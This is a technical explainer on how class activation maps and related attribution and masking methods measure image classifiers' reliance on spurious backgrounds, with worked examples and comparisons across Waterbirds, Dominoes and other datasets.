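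Removing one token at a time can miss reliance on a large background. If a lake fills 100 tokens, removing one leaves 99 that still show water, so the probability may hardly change even for a network that uses only the lake. The index based on the largest influence tends to be higher when more tokens lie outside the box, because it takes the maximum of more values. Small objects leave more tokens outside the box, which alone could explain some of their higher values. The boxes are also imperfect, since in some pictures of rapeseed fields they enclose only a few of the plants.

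### Which findings depend on the measure?

In all three studies of natural images, accuracy did not determine reliance. Where the studies overlap, they also show that training affects it. In two of them, many networks relied on spurious parts of the image for the same classes. For example, "ping-pong ball", "puck" and "space bar" had the highest largest-influence values for all three of Kang and colleagues' networks. When a ball fills only a single token, the table and the player can help any network classify the image, so much of this reliance probably comes from the photographs and their labels.

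The ranking of architectures depends on the measure. Transformers look worse under noise but not on Spurious ImageNet, and each result may be biased in the direction reported. CLIP's results also vary by measure. Its zero-shot transformers had the lowest Relative Core Sensitivity of all, while a classifier built on a CLIP transformer scored 0.912 on Spurious ImageNet, about as high as the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The zero-shot models and this classifier also choose a class in different ways, so the measure may not be the only cause of the difference.

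Adversarially trained ResNets did poorly in both comparisons, scoring 0.630 and 0.651 on Spurious ImageNet. However, the researchers had used the first of these networks to find the spurious features, and it was one of the four they used to select the images.

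## How does a class activation map score the parts of an image?

A class activation map (CAM) divides the network's score for a class among the image's locations. It needs only one unaltered image and the network's activations, whereas most of the measures described so far require someone to alter images or sort the test set into groups. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAMs as a way to find objects with a network trained only on image labels, without object locations.

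### From feature maps to the class score

Each feature map in the last convolutional layer shows how strongly a learned pattern, such as a bill or ripples on water, appears at each location. With average pooling, the final linear layer receives only the average of each map. With $A_j(u)$ again standing for the value of map $j$ at location $u$, and $N$ for the number of locations, the score of class $c$ is

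$$S_c = \sum_j w_j^c\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_u A_j(u)\Big) + b_c,$$

where $w_j^c$ are the weights and $b_c$ is a constant, the bias. The order of the two sums doesn't matter, so one can add over the maps first:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u M_c(u) + b_c, \qquad M_c(u) = \sum_j w_j^c A_j(u).$$

The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map. The class score is the average of this map plus the bias, which isn't tied to any location. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy, and they use a sum instead of the average used here, which changes only the scale. To display the map, one enlarges it to the size of the image and overlays it in colour.

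### A worked example

Suppose a photo shows a waterbird in the top left quarter and water everywhere else. The network has two feature maps, one active on the bird and one on the water:

$$A_{\text{bird}} = \begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{water}} = \begin{bmatrix}0&1\\2&3\end{bmatrix}.$$

If the weights for "waterbird" are 2 and 1, the class activation map is

$$M = 2A_{\text{bird}} + A_{\text{water}} = \begin{bmatrix}8&1\\2&3\end{bmatrix}.$$

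The class activation map's average is 14/4 = 3.5. Pooling first gives the same result, since the two feature maps average 1 and 1.5, and 2 × 1 + 1 × 1.5 = 3.5. The bird accounts for 8 of the 14 units of score, or 57%, and the water for the other 43%.

In this example, a swap test gives the same split. Suppose a landbird contributes −8 instead of 8, and a forest contributes −1, −2 and −3 instead of 1, 2 and 3. Swapping the bird then changes the class score by 4 and swapping the background changes it by 3, so the Core Effect Percentage is 4/7, also 57%. The two figures match because each swap exactly reverses a part's contribution, which may not happen in a real swap.

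### Grad-CAM

The original method works only if average pooling and a single linear layer follow the last feature maps. Other networks, such as VGG-16, pass the maps through several fully connected layers, so no single weight links a map to a class. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers and retrained the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, who wanted maps for existing networks without retraining, report in *Grad-CAM* (2016) that this change raised VGG-16's classification error on ImageNet from 30.4% to 33.4%.

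Grad-CAM replaces the weight with an average gradient. The gradient $\partial S_c/\partial A_j(u)$ is the rate at which the class score changes when the activation at one location increases slightly:

$$\alpha_j^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_j(u)}, \qquad M_c^{\text{Grad}}(u) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j^c A_j(u)\Big).$$

The ReLU sets negative scores to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues added it to show only evidence for the class, since locations with negative scores often belong to other objects. When they left it out, the error in locating ImageNet objects rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. This is a good reason to use the ReLU for finding objects, but a weaker one for measuring reliance, because evidence against a class matters there too.

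### XGrad-CAM

A plain average of gradients counts locations where a feature map is inactive as much as those where it is active. Suppose a map has the value 4 at the bird and 0 at the other three locations, and the gradient is 1 at the bird and −1 elsewhere. The average gradient is −0.5, so Grad-CAM gives the bird a score of −2, which the ReLU sets to zero even though the bird's activation raised the class score.

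Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, derived different weights from two requirements. "Sensitivity" means that the total score a feature map adds to the attribution map should equal the drop in the class score when one sets that feature map to zero. "Conservation" means that the scores at all locations should add up to the class score. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the class score is

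$$S_c = \sum_j\sum_u \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_j(u)}\,A_j(u) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ collects the effects of the biases in later layers. Feature map $j$ therefore contributes the inner sum, while an attribution map with weight $\alpha_j^c$ gives it $\alpha_j^c\sum_u A_j(u)$. Setting the two equal yields the XGrad-CAM weight:

$$\alpha_j^c = \sum_u \frac{A_j(u)}{\sum_v A_j(v)}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_j(u)}.$$

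This is also an average of the gradients, but it weights each location by its activation. In the example above, the weight is 1 and the bird's score is 4, which is the amount the bird contributed.

The derivation ignores $\varepsilon$ and how removing one feature map changes the gradients of the others. Fu and colleagues found both effects small on average in the last layers of five standard networks. On VGG-16, XGrad-CAM reduced the relative error in sensitivity from 31% to 9% and in conservation from 30% to 5%. The practical gain was smaller. Masking the highest-scoring fifth of the pixels lowered the predicted class's probability by an average of 49.1% with XGrad-CAM and 46.9% with Grad-CAM.

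For a ResNet, the choice among these methods makes no difference at the last convolutional layer. Average pooling makes the gradient equal to $w_j^c/N$ at every location, so its plain and weighted averages are also $w_j^c/N$. The maps are the original CAM divided by $N$, apart from the ReLU. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues used XGrad-CAM on a ResNet-50 but credited it to the Grad-CAM paper, an error that is harmless because the two methods give the same map at the last convolutional layer of that network.

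### Turning a map into a number

To measure the split, one needs a mask that marks the causal part, such as the outline of the bird. One can then compute either the mean score per pixel in a part $P$ or that part's share of the total score:

$$\text{mean}_P = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{u\in P} M_c^+(u), \qquad \text{share}_P = \frac{\sum_{u\in P} M_c^+(u)}{\sum_u M_c^+(u)},$$

where $M_c^+$ is the map without its negative scores and $|P|$ is the number of pixels in the part. The two can rank the parts differently, as in these invented cases, where the mean score is always three times as high on the bird as on the background.

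| Area covered by the bird | Mean score, bird | Mean score, background | Bird's share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 25% |
| 25% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% |

When the bird covers a tenth of the image, its mean is higher than the background's, but three quarters of the score still lies on the background. The bird gets more than half of the score only if the ratio of its mean to the background's exceeds the ratio of the background's area to the bird's, which is 9 to 1 in this case.

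The share is a closer measure of reliance, because the class score of a network with average pooling is the average over the whole map. But the share favours large parts. If the map were uniform, the background in the first case would get 90% of the score, even though the two means would be equal. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues report means. In Dominoes the two halves have the same area, so the share would give the same ranking. In Waterbirds the bird is usually smaller than its background, so it can have the higher mean without contributing most of the score.

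### Negative evidence and the choice of class

The ReLU can hide a part that strongly affects the output. Put the waterbird of the worked example in the forest, and the map for "waterbird" becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix}8&-1\\-2&-3\end{bmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\;\text{ReLU}\;}\; \begin{bmatrix}8&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The bird now has 100% of the positive score, although the forest has cut the class score from 3.5 to 0.5. Swaps would still give a Core Effect Percentage of 57%, because the classifier is the same. Calculating the bird's share from the absolute values of the scores before the ReLU would also give 57%.

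The map also depends on the class. If the weights for "landbird" are the exact opposite, the "landbird" map of the same photo puts all its positive score on the forest. The same network and image can therefore produce a map with all its positive score on the causal part or all of it on the spurious part. For a misclassified image, the map for the predicted class shows the evidence for the mistake, and the map for the true class shows the evidence that was too weak to prevent it. Zhou and colleagues found similar differences within one building, where the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

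### Resolution and receptive fields

The last feature maps for a standard 224 by 224 pixel image often have only 7 by 7 locations, so each location stands for a 32 by 32 pixel square. Selvaraju and colleagues found that even 14 by 14 maps missed the thin frames of bicycles.

Enlarging such a map also moves some of the score across the bird's outline. Suppose a bird fills exactly one location, not at the map's edge, and only that location has a positive score. Bilinear interpolation, the usual way to enlarge the map, blends each value into the neighbouring squares. Three quarters of the score stays within the square's width and three quarters within its height, so 56% stays on the bird. The other 44% falls on the background, to which the network gave no score.

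The activation at a location also depends on a much larger area of the image than the square it stands for. This area, the receptive field, grows with every convolutional layer. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) permanently cut the connections from the lower nine of the fourteen rows in the last feature maps of a VGG-like network. The five remaining rows stand for the top 80 rows of pixels, but their activations depended on the top 170. A high score at the bird's location can therefore come partly from the water around it, and a mask drawn on the pixels cannot separate the bird's contribution from the water's.

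In that network, Grad-CAM also gave positive scores to pixels that could not affect the output, because it applies one weight to a whole feature map even if later layers use only part of it. HiResCAM, a variant that weights each location separately, avoids this problem. The problem also doesn't occur in networks that end with average pooling followed by a linear layer, because every location in a feature map then has the same weight.

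### Choosing a layer, and the state of the method in 2026

Earlier layers have finer feature maps, such as 56 by 56, and smaller receptive fields. But their features are simple edges and textures, so the resulting class activation maps are noisy and less specific to a class. The bias term $\varepsilon$ is also large in early layers, so the derivation of XGrad-CAM does not hold there.

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, try to get fine maps without the noise. Their method, RefineCAM, computes a map for the chosen layer and for each of several deeper layers, enlarges them all to the size of the image, and multiplies them location by location:

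$$M^{\text{refined}}(u) = \prod_{l' \ge l} M_{l'}(u).$$

A location keeps a high score only if it scores highly in every layer. This sharpens the outline of an object but distorts the split between object and background. If the bird scores 0.8 and the background 0.4 in each of three layers, multiplying the scores across layers raises the ratio between them from 2 to 8. A refined map therefore shows where the evidence lies better than it measures how much each part contributes.

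It is hard to check whether such a map is right because nobody knows in advance what a network uses in a real photograph. People tend to prefer maps that highlight the object, so they may reject a map that correctly shows reliance on a spurious mark. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore built a dataset of circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded picture-book scenes. The scenes come from the same distribution for every class, so they carry no information about the label. The networks reached about 99% accuracy, so it is reasonable to assume that they used the shapes and that a correct map should cover only the shape.

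They used these images to test the scores by which researchers commonly rate maps. Average Drop, a popular one, dims each pixel according to its score in the map and records how much the class probability falls. It agreed least with the known answers, and a meaningless map with the value 0.5 almost everywhere did about as well on it as real maps. ROAD was more reliable. It compares the loss of confidence after removing the highest-scoring pixels with the loss after removing the lowest-scoring ones. Domeniconi and colleagues combined it with two other quantities in a new score, ARCC:

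$$\text{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}.$$

Coherency is the correlation between the original map and a map recomputed after masking the image with the original. Complexity is the fraction of the image that the map highlights. ARCC agreed best with the known answers on the artificial dataset of shapes. On a second artificial dataset, of birds, it agreed with them about as well as ROAD did.

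RefineCAM raised the ARCC score of most maps taken from early layers. For Grad-CAM++, another variant, the score rose from 0.37 to 0.51 on a ResNet-18 but fell from 0.15 to 0.07 on a small vision transformer.

ARCC rewards maps that highlight a small area, which is a drawback for studying spurious backgrounds. If two maps both have a coherency of 0.9 and a ROAD score of 0.6, but one highlights 10% of the image and the other 70%, their ARCC values are 0.77 and 0.49. A correct map of a network that relies on a whole lake would get the lower value. The shapes dataset cannot reveal this problem because its backgrounds never predict the label. It tests whether a map can find a small object that the network uses, but not whether the map divides the score correctly when the network uses both the object and its surroundings.

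## Do the maps of ERM models point to the causal or the spurious part?

Two methods for making classifiers more robust are based on different answers to this question. Both train a network by ERM, compute an XGrad-CAM map for each training image, and hide pixels according to their scores. One hides the highest-scoring pixels to remove possible shortcuts, while the other keeps them on most datasets, on the assumption that they show the causal part.

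### Two assumptions about high scores

*MaskTune* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) computes the map for the class that the trained network predicts, even if that class is wrong. It blanks out every location whose score is more than two standard deviations above the image's mean score. It then trains the network for one more epoch on the masked images, with a small learning rate to preserve what the network has learned. With the part it first relied on hidden, such as the lake, the network has to use another part, perhaps the bird, to keep its loss low.

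Their simplest test uses handwritten digits. A small blue square sits in the top left corner of 99% of the training images of digits 0 to 4 and 1% of the training images of digits 5 to 9. The ERM network's map highlights only the square. After the extra epoch, the map also highlights the digit.

Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues argue in *Decompose-and-Compose* that where the high scores fall depends on how easily a network can predict the label from each part across the whole dataset, so high scores do not necessarily mark the spurious part. The bird matches the label in every image but the background does not, so the bird may be the better predictor overall. The scores should be higher on the spurious part only when that part is very easy to learn.

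They also attribute a stronger claim to MaskTune than its authors make. Taghanaki and colleagues write that the method hides the first clues "whether they are spurious or not", and expect a network that uses more clues to be more robust, even if some of the new clues are spurious too.

### Scores on the two parts

To test the assumption, Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on Waterbirds and another on Dominoes. They sorted the training images of each dataset into four equal groups by loss, and averaged the XGrad-CAM score over the causal pixels and over the spurious pixels in each group. On Waterbirds, the bird scored higher than the background. On Dominoes, the digit scored higher than the car or truck. Both contrasts were sharpest in the images with the lowest loss. (The paper's text and its figure caption assign the panels to the two datasets differently,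 and only the caption fits the printed scores.)

The figure also gives scores for what appear to be four example images from each dataset, probably in order of rising loss.

| Example | Waterbirds: bird | Waterbirds: background | Dominoes: vehicle | Dominoes: digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

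In the Waterbirds examples, the bird's score falls by more than half while the background's hardly changes.

The Dominoes examples contain only two values, probably because of the map's resolution. A ResNet-50 shrinks an image by a factor of 32 before its last feature maps, so a 64 by 32 pixel image has only two locations in those maps, one for each half. Common software rescales every map to run from 0 to 1 and then enlarges it by bilinear interpolation. The two halves then average 0.125 and 0.875, whatever the original scores were. If this happened, a Dominoes score shows which half scored higher but not by how much. A digit would get 0.88 whether it scored slightly higher than the vehicle or supplied all the evidence.

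On Waterbirds, the same rescaling would also remove any score that the whole image shares. A map with 6 on the bird and 5 everywhere on the background would become 1 on the bird and 0 on the background.

The two datasets show that correlation strength alone does not determine which part gets the high scores. The correlation is weaker on Dominoes ($p$ = 90%) than on Waterbirds ($p$ = 95%), yet the maps give higher scores to the spurious part on Dominoes and to the causal part on Waterbirds. Ease of learning is a plausible reason, since the difference between a 0 and a 1 is much simpler than the difference between a lake and a forest. But Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues did not measure ease separately, for example by training a network on each half of the Dominoes images. The datasets also differ in image size and in how much of the image each part covers.

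### Cutting images apart and recombining them

Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues use the maps to build new training images. They first need to cut each image in two, and they choose the cut with a procedure called adaptive masking:

1. Hide the lowest-scoring 20% of the pixels, then 40%, 60% and 80%, and record the network's loss each time.
2. Find the "elbow", the point at which the loss starts to climb steeply.
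3. Keep the pixels that are still visible at the elbow.

Here are invented losses for one image.

| Pixels hidden | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The elbow is where the curve lies furthest from the straight line between its two ends. Here it is at 60%, so the mask keeps the top 40% of the pixels. Because the steps are coarse, the mask always keeps at least a fifth of the image, even if the bird takes up less than that.

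The next step combines two images with different labels. If $m_i$ is 1 on the kept pixels of image $x_i$ and 0 elsewhere, the new image is

$$\hat{x} = m_i \odot x_i + (1-m_i)\odot(1-m_j)\odot x_j + (1-m_i)\odot m_j\, b .$$

The first term is the kept part of $x_i$. The second fills the area around it with the discarded part of $x_j$. The third fills the hole left by the kept part of $x_j$ with the average colour $b$ of the batch. The new image takes the label of $x_i$.

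Suppose $x_i$ shows a waterbird on a lake, $x_j$ shows a landbird in a forest, and both masks keep the bird. The result is a waterbird in a forest with the label "waterbird", which is a new minority image. If both masks keep the background instead, the result is a landbird on a lake, again with the label "waterbird". That image trains the network to rely on the background, so one has to invert the masks before combining the images.

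The procedure uses only images with a low loss, such as the lowest 60% of each batch on Waterbirds. Their maps are more likely to mark content that predicts the label, and most of these images come from the majority groups, which the recombination requires. The final step retrains only the last layer, using both the original and recombined images.

### Which masks work better?

Running the method with both the original and the inverted masks is a second way to test whether the high scores fall on the causal or the spurious part. If the original masks work better, the high-scoring region contains more of the causal part. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the validation sets.

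| Dataset | $p$ in training | Original masks | Inverted masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 90% | 19.6% | 89.2% |
| Waterbirds | 95% | 88.4% | 22.6% |
| MetaShift, objects | 100% | 79% | 45% |
| CelebA | not set by design | 84.6% | 83.9% |

On three datasets the difference is large and agrees with the average scores where Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues reported them. MetaShift adds to the evidence that correlation strength is not the deciding factor. Among the three datasets with a known $p$, the maps point to the spurious part only where the correlation is weakest. Pretraining may contribute to this, because ImageNet has many classes of birds and dogs but none for handwritten digits.

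On CelebA, the choice of mask hardly matters. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues suggest that the maps cover only some of the hair, so the inverted masks also contain hair. They also balanced the two hair colours when they retrained the last layer on this dataset, which could raise worst-group accuracy with either kind of mask. The CelebA result therefore provides little evidence about what the maps highlight.

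This test is more informative than the average scores because it checks what the high-scoring region contains. But it does not measure reliance, because a mask can separate bird from background cleanly even if the network gives the two almost equal weight.

The maps alone are also not enough to tell which masks to use. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues chose between them by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels for those images. Average accuracy would work on Waterbirds only because its validation set shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, as Pagliardini and colleagues note. On that set, the network trained with inverted masks averaged 63.2%. If it classified nearly all majority images correctly, it would average about 96% on images with the same mix of groups as the training set, and the wrong choice of masks would be easy to miss.

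### Do high scores on the bird mean that the network relies on it?

The Waterbirds network has a worst-group accuracy of only 70.8%, although its maps favour the bird. These findings are compatible because, even in its worst group, the network follows the bird in at least seven out of ten conflicts between bird and background. A network can depend mainly on the bird and still rely on the background when the bird is small or unusual.

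*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) shows this pattern in a different kind of classifier. It tested a concept-based model on 1,000 Waterbirds images shown whole, with only the foreground visible, and with the foreground removed.

| Visible content | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Majority groups | Minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 84.7% | 70.5% | 97.6% and 98.2% | 70.5% and 77.0% |
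| Foreground only | 84.1% | 78.1% | 88.7% and 89.3% | 78.1% and 84.1% |
| Background only | 61.3% | 30.3% | 90.6% and 97.3% | 30.3% and 34.5% |

Without the background, the model did about as well on average. It lost nine points on the majority groups and gained seven or eight on the minority groups, so the background had been affecting its answers for both. The model is not a plain ERM network, and its own segments defined the foreground. But Kirichenko and colleagues' test with grey backgrounds, described earlier, gave a similar result for a plain ERM network.

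The Dominoes result is harder to explain. The ERM network trained on Dominoes has a worst-group accuracy of 72.8%, so it too usually follows the causal part when the two parts conflict. By this measure, the two networks rely almost equally on the spurious part, yet one network's maps point to the causal part and the other's point to the spurious part.

There are several possible reasons. The maps come from training images, most of which belong to the majority groups, where both parts indicate the same class. The part that scores higher in these images may not be the part that determines the prediction when the two indicate different classes. The two-location map would also not show how narrowly the digit outscores the vehicle. Finally, the image is so small that each location in the last feature maps of a ResNet-50 has a receptive field covering both halves, so a high score at the digit's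 location may partly come from the vehicle.

### How MaskTune does on the same datasets

Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues report worst-group test accuracies that are the opposite of what we would expect if MaskTune worked by hiding the spurious part. In that case, it should help on Dominoes, where the high scores lie on the digit, and do harm on Waterbirds, where they lie on the bird.

| Dataset | High scores lie on | ERM | MaskTune | *Decompose-and-Compose* |
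|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | bird | 70.8% | 86.4% | 92.3% |
| MetaShift, objects | cat or dog | 61.3% | 66.3% | 78.3% |
| Dominoes | digit | 72.8% | 65.8% | 89.2% |
| CelebA | unclear | 41.7% | 79.4% | 81.9% |

MaskTune's gain over ERM on Waterbirds is probably much smaller than the 15.6 points in the table. Taghanaki and colleagues found two faults in the dataset. Some of the background photographs already contained birds, so an image labelled "landbird" could also show a waterbird, and some landbird species had the wrong label. They removed or corrected these images. On the corrected data, ERM reached 80.8% and MaskTune 86.4%, with an average accuracy of 93.0% for MaskTune. The table in *Decompose-and-Compose* lists the same MaskTune figures, including their spreads, next to an ERM result of 70.8%. It marks them as results of new experiments, but the exact match suggests that they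 come from the MaskTune paper and the corrected data. The gain would then be 5.6 points.

Even a gain of 5.6 points needs an explanation if the masks hide birds. One possible explanation is that they hide only part of each bird. Few locations score more than two standard deviations above the mean, so a mask may cover the head but leave the wings and feet visible, and the network then learns to use more of the bird. Results on the Background Challenge, which uses ImageNet photographs with altered backgrounds, fit this explanation. MaskTune raised accuracy from 85.6% to 88.1% on objects without a background, and from 89.8% to 91.1% on objects with a new background typical of their class.

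Masking may also help whichever part of the image it covers. *TExplain* (2023) compared several kinds of masking on Waterbirds with a vision transformer. Worst-group accuracy was 89.8% for ERM, 91.7% after masking random areas and 95.2% with MaskTune. But the ERM and MaskTune results varied by 8.1 and 5.3 points between runs, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

It is unclear what the masks hid in the Dominoes images. If the map has only two locations, each score lies one standard deviation from their mean, so a threshold of two standard deviations would hide nothing. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues may have used another threshold or an earlier layer. With a lower threshold, the mask would hide whichever half scored higher. In images like the third and fourth Dominoes examples above, that half is the vehicle, so the extra epoch would train the network to use the digit. MaskTune's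 results are therefore weak evidence about where the high scores lie on either dataset.

### Conflicting reports about Waterbirds

Several other papers describe the maps of ERM networks on Waterbirds, and most report high scores on the background. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) applied Grad-CAM to randomly selected test images and found that an ERM-trained ResNet-50 focused on the background, including when it was wrong. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) found the same for both correct and incorrect predictions. Venkataramani, Dutta and colleagues, in *Causal Feature Alignment*, used XGrad-CAM on a few random test images and concluded that ERM models often focus on the background. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*,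 describe high scores spread across the whole image, with a considerable share on the background.

Pretraining cannot explain most of this disagreement. Venkataramani et al., Park et al. and Hosseini Noohdani et al. all started from a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights. Park et al. list a worst-group accuracy of 69.1% for ERM, close to the 70.8% in *Decompose-and-Compose*. Other training choices can matter a great deal. In *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022), training on randomly altered copies of the images (data augmentation) raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 80.7%. Two networks trained with ERM on Waterbirds may therefore rely on the background to quite different degrees.

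**Correlation strength** explains some of the reports. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) shows a map centred on the water, but its network was trained on a version of Waterbirds with $p$ = 100%, which has no minority images. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) used versions with $p$ = 95% and $p$ = 100%, and the additional example maps in its appendix come from the 100% version. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), ERM's worst-group accuracy was 74.9% with minority groups in the training set and 33.4% without them. Removing these groups would presumably shift the maps towards the background as well.

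Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM give the same map at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, so the scoring rule does not separate them. Petryk and colleagues used RISE, which repeatedly hides random areas of the image and records how the output changes, so its maps could differ. The way people summarise a map probably matters more. For example, a map could have the scores of the first Waterbirds example, 0.79 on the bird and 0.30 on the background, with the bird covering 15% of the picture.

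| Summary of the map | Result | Apparent focus |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score per pixel | 0.79 and 0.30 | bird |
| Location of the highest score | on the bird | bird |
| Share of the total score | 32% and 68% | background |

A reader could fairly describe such a map as dispersed over the background, even though the mean score for the bird is more than twice that for the background.

The second row of the table is the "pointing game", in which a map passes if its highest score lies inside the object's outline. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *CAMAL* that this test ignores any other scores on spurious regions. Petryk and colleagues used it on both versions of Waterbirds, and their method outperformed all the others, including ERM, by 9.4 points at $p$ = 95% and 12.8 points at $p$ = 100%. No method can pass on more than 100% of images, so ERM's highest score must have missed the bird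 in at least 9.4% and 12.8% of them, respectively, but it could still have been on the bird in most images.

**The choice of images** favours the background in the reports that conflict with *Decompose-and-Compose*. That paper averaged over training images, of which 5% belong to the minority groups, whereas the others mostly show test images, of which half do. When the network misclassifies a minority image, the map for the predicted class should highlight the background. The Waterbirds maps in the appendix of *Decompose-and-Compose* all come from images that the ERM network misclassified, so they may give a different impression from the paper's averages.

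This cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the reports also describe networks focusing on the background in images they classified correctly. But both reports rely on a few printed maps, and the size of the object can change the result. *Corner Cases* (2025) pasted objects of different sizes onto backgrounds and found with Grad-CAM that a network ignored background cues when the object was larger. A few pictures of small birds could therefore suggest much more reliance on the background than an average over the dataset would.

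*Causal Feature Alignment* also contains indirect evidence from more images. To find the bird in a training image, Venkataramani and colleagues used a segmentation program to propose several regions and compared each with the XGrad-CAM map. Their algorithm, as printed, suggests the region that overlaps best with the map, measured by the lowest Dice loss. People who reviewed the suggestions for Waterbirds found the correct region in 96% of cases. If the algorithm ran as printed, the map matched the bird better than it matched any other proposed region in nearly every image, which supports Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues.

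The paper's text gives a different reason for choosing the lowest score, which is that the map often highlights the spurious part. That reason makes sense only if a low score means little overlap with the map. But a photograph usually contains many regions, and the one with the least overlap would often be scenery. The 96% success rate is therefore easier to explain if the algorithm works as printed and the high scores were mostly on the birds.

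## When do attribution maps reveal spurious reliance, and when do they miss it?

The best-known success of attribution maps involves photographs of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network pretrained on other images. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises an image by the statistics of its small patches. Both recognised horses well. The paper compared them using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the model so that the pixel scores add up to the output.

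The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. The other classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the photograph's source. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened that classifier's "horse" prediction and hardly affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the other classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". Researchers call this a "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. The horse was responding to its questioners' facial expressions, according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024).

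### What made the tag visible

Lapuschkin and colleagues first noticed the tag in individual maps, then showed that an automated analysis could find it too. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis, computes a map for every image of a class and groups similar maps together. The horse maps fell into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags on upright pictures, and tags on wide pictures. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* recreates this analysis with newer tools.

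The tag was easy to spot because it was small, stayed near one corner, did not touch the horse and, as a line of text, was clearly not part of it. It was also common. If a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag, a random sample of ten will include at least one tagged picture 89% of the time. For a cue in 1% of the pictures, that chance falls to 10%, and it takes about 300 maps to have a 95% chance of seeing the cue at least once.

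Grouping the maps also exposed a cue that the researchers had missed when they looked through the neural network's maps for all 20 classes. They had padded the borders of the photographs to make them square, as the network required. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding method strongly affected the output. High scores along the edge are harder to dismiss as noise when they appear in a whole group of maps than when they appear in only one.

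Grouping attribution maps by where their high scores lie works best for cues that appear in the same place across images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) instead divides each image into meaningful segments, such as "sky" or "person", and summarises the scores for each kind of segment across many images. This method revealed shortcuts that varied in position, appeared in few images and had little effect on accuracy.

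### Maps compared with swaps

The horse tag example shows that a map can reveal a real cue, but not how well maps measure the amount of reliance. On Dominoes, Chew and Wang directly compared the swap-based Core Effect Percentage with the share of the Grad-CAM map on the causal half, for networks trained or refitted in different ways.

| Network | Core Effect Percentage | Grad-CAM share on the causal half |
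|---|---|---|
| Trained without the correlation | 95.6% | 91.0% |
| ERM | 69.9% | 66.8% |
| ERM, last layer refitted | 81.6% | 70.0% |
| ERM, last layer and last convolutional layer refitted | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| ERM, refitted with an extra fully connected layer | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| Deep Attention Reweighting | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Attention trained to predict the digit | 6.1% | 2.2% |

The two measures broadly agree. They rank the two variants of last-layer retraining differently, but the gaps of 2.7 and 2.9 points are not much larger than the variation between runs (1.2 to 1.8 points).

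The swaps and the maps differ more clearly for ordinary last-layer retraining. Retraining closed 46% of the gap between ERM and the network trained without the correlation when measured by the swaps, but only 13% when measured by the maps. Someone who looked only at the maps would conclude that retraining had achieved little.

One possible reason is that a map divides up the score itself, whereas a swap measures how much the score changes. Suppose the vehicle half adds 7 to the score for "truck", and the digit half adds 3 whichever digit it shows. The digit then gets 30% of the map, even though swapping it for another digit doesn't change the score and the Core Effect Percentage is 100%.

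Dominoes is also an unusually favourable test for maps. The two parts never overlap, they have equal areas, and every image contains a digit.

### Hidden tags, stripes and blur

Someone who checks a model often doesn't know what cue to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation with models they had deliberately trained to rely on an artificial signal. The models estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray, or named a dog's breed. The researchers added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

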